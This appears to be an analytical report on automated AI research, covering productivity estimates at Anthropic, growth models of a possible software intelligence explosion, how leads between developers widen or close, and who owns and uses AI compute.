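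Surveys have a similar problem. Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026, and the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic found this plausible, though it thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that the company had not made clear what "four times" meant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, distinguishes several possible meanings:

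- AI is as useful as making every employee work four times faster at everything, including meetings and thinking.
- AI is as useful as having four times as many employees.
- Last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

The first is worth much more than the second, because a team of four rarely gets as much done as one person working four times as fast. The third includes low-value work that staff took on only because AI made it easy. The share of work that AI does is a separate measure, so neither 80% of the code nor 26% of the research converts directly into a speed-up. Redwood Research guessed that even if AI wrote 90% of the code, engineers would probably be less than twice as productive.

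METR had already criticised a survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a less capable model. The survey had a small sample, coarse answer options and problems with its framing, and Anthropic's summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions.

Controlled trials should be more reliable than surveys, which tend to overstate the benefit of AI tools, but they have had problems too. METR's first trial, using data from early 2025, found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why the follow-up trial gave an unreliable answer. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably removed some of those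 who gained most from it. The researchers also could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once. The trial therefore probably understated the benefit.

Even a true fourfold speed-up of staff would not make AI progress four times faster. Redwood Research uses a simple model:

rate of progress = ⅔ × (labour^0.55 × compute^0.45) + ⅓

Labour is how many times faster the staff work, and compute is how many times as much computing power they have for experiments. The final third is progress from larger training runs, which faster staff do not affect. If staff work four times faster with the same compute, the bracket comes to about 2.15 and overall progress to about 1.75 times the old rate. The exponents are uncertain, and with 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for compute, which Redwood Research also considers possible, overall progress is only about 1.3 times the old rate.

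Redwood Research guessed that AI made staff about 1.55 times faster. In the same model, that speeds up overall progress by a factor of less than 1.2, whereas METR later estimated a factor of 2. Either the effect grew quickly during 2026 or the guess was too low. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. The critics had good reasons to distrust the survey, but by METR's estimate they underestimated the speed-up.

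Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate. She reasons that for AI to double overall progress, algorithms would have to improve about two to three times faster, because larger training runs still supply part of the gain. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or about four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times, which is fairly close to her figure but has the usual weaknesses of self-reports.

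### How the bottleneck moves

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, 10 running experiments, and 10 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the same work takes 22 hours, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as productive. Even if coding took no time at all, the researcher would be only twice as productive. With the tenfold speedup, deciding and interpreting take up nearly half the researcher's time, up from a quarter, so further gains depend on speeding up that work.

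METR's Thomas Kwa used this kind of reasoning to argue that code counts are somewhat informative. If research needed coding and other work in fixed proportions, as in the example, researchers could not usefully produce more than twice as much code, but Anthropic's staff produced eight times as much. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, assuming that each line was worth as much as before. That assumption is doubtful for the reasons above, and others at METR disagreed with him. One reply described a team that could test product ideas much faster with AI but found good ones about as often as before.

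The companies also expect bottlenecks. Anthropic warns that human review will hold up development if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects compute to matter more as other limits ease.

Judgement is the clearest remaining limit. On 20 November 2026, METR updated its tests of AI research ability in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's best-known measure is how long people need for the tasks a model can complete, which rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours two years later. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and the results were uneven, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).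 Models kept improving exponentially on some tasks. But when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Epoch AI got a similar result that month when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. *Our latest work* reports that none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees, including the two that lead its capabilities index.

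Anthropic replies that AI research needs brilliant ideas less often than people think. It says that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that Claude is good at this. Judgement may also improve with training, as other abilities have. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of the detail. For now, the few people who choose research directions can each steer far more work than before, so their choices matter more.

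### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from frontier developers, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Seventeen described a path from better coding tools to AI that runs whole research projects. One professor predicted that once people became the bottleneck, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier developers.

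The interviewers also asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up AI research. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. In a stricter count of the 20 who answered clearly, half expected companies to keep the models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government action. The sample was also far from random, since Field and colleagues invited 182 people and recruited partly through papers and workshops on self-improving AI.

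Interviewees who expected secrecy most often cited competition, since a company that sells its best research tool also speeds up its rivals. Ten interviewees mentioned that compute is limited and that chips serving customers cannot run experiments at the same time. One of them suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would gain more by using the model than by selling it.

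The main argument on the other side was also about money. A start-up founder pointed out that AI companies need to raise enormous sums every year and must show investors growing revenue, which is hard to do with a model that nobody can buy. Another interviewee expected companies to get around this by training a powerful model, keeping it internal, and distilling it into cheaper ones for sale. Sales of the cheaper models would then fund the research, while customers would have no access to the model used to do it.

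## Whether automated research turns a small lead into a large one

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed does not show whether the company is pulling ahead of its rivals. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that because AI can help make smarter AI, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). This remark combines three claims that people often treat as one: progress accelerates, the leader pulls away, and the lead lasts.

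Each claim can be true while the next is false. If every developer speeds up and copies the others within days, progress accelerates but no developer gains a large lead. A developer might also gain a large lead for a few months, then lose all of it because it has run out of improvements to find.

### The growth model

Researchers usually study the question with a model that economists built for technological progress in general. Chan and colleagues apply it to a developer that has fully automated its research and whose stock of chips stays the same. The developer's software level, A, measures how much AI work it gets out of those chips. The argument has three steps:

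1. Research labour grows with A. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality.
2. More labour speeds up progress. The number λ (lambda) measures by how much. If λ is 1, twice the labour doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, it raises the speed only about 1.4 times, because researchers duplicate each other's work.
3. Ideas get harder to find as A rises. The number β (beta) measures how quickly.

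With E for research labour, this gives

dA/dt = E^λ × A^(1−β)

and, since E is proportional to A,

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. The growth rate of the software is therefore c × A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is greater than β. The returns to research effort, r, are the ratio of the two:

r = λ / β

Roughly speaking, r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling, so progress accelerates. If r is 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is below 1, it slows. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β, a different number that passes 1 at the same point.)

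The automated workforce would be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, although the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

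### How good the estimates of r are

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, which would mean that progress accelerates after full automation. But two of the three 90% intervals include values below 1, and the widest runs from 0.38 to 2.71.

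Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress might speed up. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of A takes about 76% as long as the one before. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of how fast training efficiency is improving. Nine doublings would then take about 17 months, after which software would improve more than ten times as fast as at the start.

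This calculation uses the difference between λ and β, which is harder to estimate from the data than their ratio, r. If both numbers were half as large, r would be the same, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17. A λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas the models Ord describes assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

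The tenfold figure also applies only to software. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes about half of recent AI progress to better software and half to more compute. On that split, if software improved ten times as fast and compute kept growing at its usual rate, AI overall would improve about 5.5 times as fast.

Chan and colleagues detail several weaknesses in the historical data. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in each subfield, which misses work in neighbouring fields. They measured how efficiently developers train models, but the size of an automated workforce depends on how efficiently the models run. Compute also grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains credited to researchers may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. But the estimates mostly leave out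 improvements made after pre-training, which would make r too low.

The evidence therefore makes acceleration after full automation plausible, but it is much too weak to support a date. Even a good estimate of r would cover only a limited period, and returns may change later. Ord shows that such an estimate therefore cannot confirm or rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular formula for growth.

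### Two developers three months apart

Suppose that two developers have the same chips and equally good methods, but one started automated research three months before the other. Each developer's software grows according to

dA/dt = A^(1+s)

starting from A = 1, with time in years. Here s is λ − β, so it is positive when r is above 1, zero when r is 1, and negative when r is below 1. The table shows how many times better the leader's software is than the follower's.

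| s | r | Month 3 | Month 21 | Month 21, if the follower can copy everything after one month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | above 1 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| −0.5 | below 1 | 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

When s is 0.5, the leader's software reaches 64 by month 21, while the follower's reaches only 16. With Chan and colleagues' average s of 0.39, the leader's advantage would be about twofold.

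Without copying, the follower stays exactly three months behind in every row, but the amount of progress made in three months changes. When s is 0.5, the leader's software is growing eight times as fast at month 21 as at the start, so the three-month gap contains about 17 months of progress at the original pace.

A large enough one-off speedup from automation can therefore create a large gap even if r is low and progress never becomes self-sustaining. Ord gives the example of automation that permanently makes research ten times faster. If growth in the s = 0 case sped up tenfold for both developers, with the follower still three months behind, the leader's advantage would settle at about 12 times instead of 1.3 times. A permanent doubling, like the one METR estimated at Anthropic, would raise it to about 1.65 times.

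A measures efficiency, not intelligence, so a fourfold advantage means that the leader can run four times as many equally good AI researchers on the same chips. Ord points out that progress can look very different on different scales. For example, chess Elo ratings are logarithms of a player's underlying strength, so a steady rise in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. If the number of doublings of A is what matters, the leader at month 21 is only two ahead, having made six to the follower's four.

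The example also assumes that both developers do research at the same speed. If the follower had more chips or better staff and worked 25% faster throughout, it would overtake the leader at month 15, whatever the value of s. Acceleration widens an existing gap, but it does not guarantee that the leader stays ahead.

### What copying does to the gap

AI developers learn from each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train on each other's outputs. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 within months while using less training compute. Open-weight models have also recently been only months behind the best closed ones.

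In the table's last column, the follower can reproduce all the leader's software one month after the leader develops it. This cuts the leader's advantage at month 21 from 4 times to 1.8 times. But the gap still widens when s is positive, since the leader makes more progress in each successive month. To hold the advantage at its original 1.3 times, the follower would have to copy the leader's work within about 13 days by month 21. Copying that is fast enough to keep rivals close at today's rate of progress might therefore be too slow later, even if nobody became more secretive.

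Automation could slow rivals' efforts to copy a leader. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) notes that AI researchers will presumably not leave a leading company to start a competitor. He sees this as a benefit to innovation, but it would also remove one way rivals learn a leader's methods. A developer that keeps its best research model internal also prevents others from distilling it.

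Sharing can speed up AI progress, which is a drawback for anyone who wants progress to be slow as well as widely spread. Burtsev models three laboratories that improve their own AI and also learn from each other. Their capabilities gradually diverge when they share little, but when they share a lot, the whole field can enter a self-amplifying phase that none of them could have reached alone. In his scenarios, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 6.1 years if the laboratories are closed and 2.8 years if they are open. He chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the durations.

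### Compute for experiments

The most disputed obstacle is the compute needed to test ideas. A million automated researchers might soon think of more experiments than a developer can run. Progress can keep accelerating if they can make up for a shortage of chips by designing better experiments, but otherwise extra researchers eventually add almost nothing.

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. Labour can largely replace compute when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits how much the other can contribute. Whitfill and Wu show that a software explosion is then possible only if ideas become easier to find so quickly that human researchers alone could have caused one. They consider this condition fairly implausible.

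Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily compute and research labour can replace each other, from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies used far more compute per employee. This suggests that the two are easy to substitute, with a σ of 2.58. But as models grew, an experiment close to the size of the best model became more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu counted these near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

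The two results give opposite answers, and we cannot tell from the data which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. The wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

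Small experiments might get around this problem. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already use very small models to predict some results at large scale, and that AI might improve these predictions. But some ideas work only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives much larger gains with a lot of training compute than with a little.

When σ is exactly 1, between the two extremes, extra labour always helps but compute still matters. Redwood Research's formula in the previous section has a σ of 1, with weights of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on compute. If λ measures the response to labour and compute together, the condition for acceleration becomes 0.55 × λ > β. Using Ho and Whitfill's averages, 0.55 × λ is 0.77 and β is 1.01, so progress would slow down even after full automation. The estimates of r above 1 are therefore weaker evidence for an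 explosion than they first appear.

A compute bottleneck would still allow a large speed-up. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought gives an example in which σ is about 0.83. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That would rule out runaway growth, but a three-month lead at that speed would equal seven and a half years of progress at today's pace.

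One of Davidson's readers objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this objection fairly compelling against the simple model, but less compelling if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, as in Whitfill and Wu's second estimate.

If experiments are the bottleneck, better software gives the leader less of an advantage and the number of chips matters more. A follower with more chips would then have a good chance of overtaking the leader.

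### Long training runs

Even with plenty of chips, a new model takes time to train. Chan and colleagues put today's longest training runs at three months or more. Ord calls the time for one pass through the feedback loop the "generation time" and argues that most models of an intelligence explosion neglect it.

He illustrates its importance with an old example by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AIs that do research double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on. If this continued, speed would become infinite after four years. But that requires arbitrarily short doublings. If each generation takes at least a week, only finitely many fit into four years, and speed cannot become infinite however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential.

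The table assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. If improvements instead take effect only at the end of a three-month development cycle, with s at 0.5, the leader's software reaches about 10 at month 21 instead of 64, and its advantage over the follower is 1.6 times instead of 4. Burtsev reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the self-amplifying part of progress can multiply only by a fixed factor per cycle, however much research the developer does.

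Developers can shorten the cycle by improving an existing model through post-training, without repeating the whole pre-training run. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient, so each generation might take less time than the last. Ord accepts that AI could reduce generation times substantially but expects each kind of improvement to have some minimum time. The fastest loops, such as rewriting the software around a model, take seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how far such workarounds can shorten the cycle.

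### Tasks that resist automation

The growth model covers only the period after AI has taken over all research. Before then, the tasks AI cannot do may hold back everything else, as in the earlier example of a researcher who can code instantly but still needs time to think.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) builds this into the model. Tadepalli objects to the usual assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks.

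Both must improve quickly enough for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. If only efficiency improves, developers have a huge supply of AI labour for some tasks and still wait for people to do the rest. If only capability improves, they spread the same chips over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, which must exceed 1:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval |
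|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 |

A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs within their ranges of uncertainty. Most of the variation in outcomes that individual inputs explain comes from the rate of efficiency progress, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of about ten. The acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

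The 49% is probably too high as a forecast, because Tadepalli's model covers only the compute that runs AI researchers. Shortages of compute for experiments and training could stop an explosion that the model allows. His capability estimate also relies on METR's measure of task length. Ord warns that this measure could rise without limit while AI still lacks abilities that the tasks don't test, such as creativity.

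Cunningham and colleagues describe how partial automation could cause "growth spurts". Suppose training a model requires two kinds of computation and AI reduces the amount needed of only one. Once very little of that kind is needed, reducing it further barely changes the total. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Early results may therefore look like the start of an explosion and then level off.

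AI might also improve faster mainly at tasks whose answers a program can check, including mathematics, coding and some AI research. Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to depend more on slow and expensive feedback from the real world. A leader could then have a large advantage in building AI but a much smaller one in a field like drug development.

### Limits on parallel work

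An automated workforce of millions helps only if its members can do different useful things at the same time. Two research teams that write the same paper add no more knowledge than one. Trammell argues that the standard growth model leaves out this limit. The model allows for diminishing returns, but it still implies that enough researchers could advance technology at any speed.

He gives the example of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers would double the factory's productivity in ten minutes. Engineers have to find possible improvements, make them, test them and start again with what they have learned. A good simulator would let them run more tests at once, but someone would have to build it first.

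AI research has similar limits. Some computations cannot start until others have finished, and adding chips does not shorten the sequence. Researchers also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. AI has an advantage in this because copies can start with the same knowledge and share records instantly. But copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced faster with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr than with a hundred Einsteins.

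The outcome depends on how quickly developers get better at using many researchers at once. If this ability keeps pace with the number of AI researchers, the standard model holds. If it improves more slowly than their number grows but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves more slowly than the technology as a whole, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely.

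Trammell does not estimate which case is likely, and says researchers have barely studied the question. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when additional agents mostly duplicate each other's work.

A limit on how many AI researchers can usefully work in parallel would help the follower. If neither developer can make good use of more than a million, a leader that can run four million gains little from the other three million. To gain more, the leader would have to be better at coordinating them, and a follower can copy its methods.

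### How strong the feedback is now

Most of these estimates concern a future in which AI does all or nearly all the research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough to keep accelerating without more staff or compute. They multiply three numbers:

- how much software improves when research effort grows, which is essentially r;
- how much research effort grows when AI becomes more capable;
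- how much more capable AI becomes when software improves.

If the product of the three numbers is above 1, each round of improvement leads to a larger one. The paper puts the first number at about 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, and the third at about 6.5, based on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For the product to exceed 1, the second number must be at least about 0.15, which means that a one-point rise in the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

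Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. They get this figure by spreading the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported in the survey over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. Since the survey probably overstated the benefit, they conclude that the loop was not yet self-sustaining. They also expect the loop to be getting stronger, because recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

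The margin is smaller than it looks. If r were 1.4, close to Ho and Whitfill's average, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 11%. A tenfold speed-up of staff over the same 16 points would be a gain of about 15% per point. Cotra inferred a speed-up of that size from METR's later assessment, but for newer models, so the gain would be spread over more points and the rate would be lower. The doubling of progress at Anthropic is thus compatible both with a loop that is still too weak to sustain itself and with one close to the threshold.

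### Whether the lead lasts

All growth of this kind must eventually end. *From AGI to ASI* expects frictions to turn even very fast growth into an S-shaped curve, though nobody knows where the curve will bend. Ord describes a likely sequence in which AI first raises the growth rate, growth then continues at a fast but steady rate once generation times stop falling, and growth finally levels off.

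A shared ceiling on software quality would erase the lead. Suppose that, in the example with s at 0.5, neither developer's software can rise above 100. The leader reaches that ceiling in the middle of month 22, when its software is about five times as good as the follower's. The follower catches up three months later. The lead is largest when the leader reaches the ceiling, so much depends on what the leader can do with it before the follower catches up.

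But developers may not all face the same ceiling. Ord notes that an explosion could stall early because of weaknesses in the AI that started it, so two developers might plateau at different levels. Burtsev adds that a new architecture or training method can allow further growth after a plateau. If the leader finds one first and keeps it secret, the gap can open again.

Revenue can also make a lead last. The two developers had the same chips throughout, but in practice a company with better models earns more and can buy more chips, which help it build still better models. Cunningham and colleagues consider it obvious that individual AI companies already benefit from this loop. The loop can increase both how long the follower takes to catch up to the leader's current position and how much progress the leader makes in that time, whereas faster software growth alone increases only the progress.

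## Who holds the chips, the models and the research data

To catch up in automated research, a developer needs chips, a model that can do the work, and knowledge of how frontier models are made. It can buy chips, and anyone can download a fairly recent model, but much of the knowledge is in private records that no developer sells.

### Chip owners and chip users

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. Most of this was in TPUs, chips that Google designs itself. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world total, up from 63% in early 2024 by Epoch AI's figures. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled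 chips or compute rented abroad.

Epoch AI has also used customs and production records to estimate where chips end up, regardless of who owns them. Since 2022, an estimated 72% have gone to the United States and about 10% to China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest.

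Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, while Google and Meta use many of their chips to serve cloud customers or to choose which posts and advertisements people see. The table gives the median estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) for December 2025. The shares assume that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

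| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of world total | Main source of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% | Rented from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% | Meta, plus some rented |
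| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% | SpaceX |

The five developers together used about 38% of the world's AI compute. The figure of 16 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start running three months after they are sold. If the delay is six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five developers' share was about half.

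Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in 2025, while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with a fifth of the world's compute, and theirs kept quadrupling each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five.

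Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Once the leading developers have taken up most of the existing supply, they can keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry more than doubles its spending every year. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast.

### Why chips matter more when AI does the research

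A company with plenty of money but few good researchers has always had to recruit them, often from rivals. Once AI can do the researchers' work, the company can run more copies of a model instead, and the number of copies depends on its chips.

Redwood Research's formula, which weights labour at 0.55 and compute at 0.45, gives a rough idea of the difference. Suppose two developers have equally good staff and software, but one has 2.8 times as many chips as the other, the ratio between OpenAI and SpaceXAI in the table. While people do the research, the developer with more chips progresses about 1.6 times as fast, because only the compute differs. Once AI does all the research, the extra chips also supply 2.8 times as much labour, so that developer progresses 2.8 times as fast. The weights are uncertain, and the gain would be smaller if the developer could not find useful work for all its AI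 researchers.

A developer with more chips has an advantage whether the returns to research effort (r) are high or low, because experiments also run on chips.

A developer can also move chips from one job to another. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025. If OpenAI decided that AI researchers were worth more than the lost sales, it could greatly enlarge its research workforce without buying more chips.

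Newer chips increase the capacity to run AI agents by more than they increase peak speed, because running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A developer that gets the latest chips first could therefore have a larger advantage than a count of H100-equivalents would show.

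### Suppliers that are also investors and rivals

Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing in November 2026 give the clearest view of how a developer pays for its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and about $45 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives a wider total of $900.9 billion, which covers all purchase and lease obligations, most of them for computing. Of that total, $70.7 billion is due within a year.

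Some of these suppliers are also Anthropic's shareholders and lenders, as Zinner (2026) points out in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, and Amazon has capped its stake at 12%, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, is covering Anthropic's chip rent through notes whose 9% interest compounds rather than being paid in cash as it comes due.

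Google thus rents computing capacity to Anthropic, owns shares in it and competes with it. If Anthropic beats Google DeepMind, Google still earns rent and its shares in Anthropic gain value. SpaceX is in a similar position. In spring 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic another supplier, but it also moved chips from SpaceX, which had the least compute of the developers in the table, to Anthropic, which already had about twice as much.

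A supplier influences a developer mainly through its ability to refuse new capacity or offer it on worse terms, though it does not direct the research done on its chips. A developer with several suppliers is better able to resist this pressure. Anthropic has at least four, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that it also plans its own data centres. Nvidia has a stronger position further up the supply chain, since its chips make up over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). Google depends on Nvidia less than the other developers do because it has its own chips, called TPUs.

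These contracts also put pressure on the developer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's bills are fixed while its customers are free to leave. If sales fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for chips that its customers weren't using. It could use them for research, but it would need lenders or investors to cover the cost, many of whom are also its suppliers.

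### How far behind the open models are

Researchers have measured how far open-weight models trail the closed models on sale, but not how far they trail the models that developers keep internal.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. By this measure, on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi had been only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but the measured lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

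The lag also depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months for general ability in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, but about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in July that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier was four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that an earlier Z.ai model was about four months behind on short tasks that test one skill, and almost seven months behind on simulated attacks against a whole network, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the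 result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. If open-weight models do lag more on long tasks, they may be further behind in AI research than their general scores suggest, because research also consists of long chains of dependent steps. None of these tests measures research ability directly.

The lag between restricted models and freely downloadable ones is short enough to limit what a developer gains by restricting a model. In April 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners because of its ability to break into computer systems. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that five months later, GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities and anyone could download it. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in warning people about a free competitor. But Epoch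 AI's experiments support their claim about the model's abilities. In those experiments, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each.

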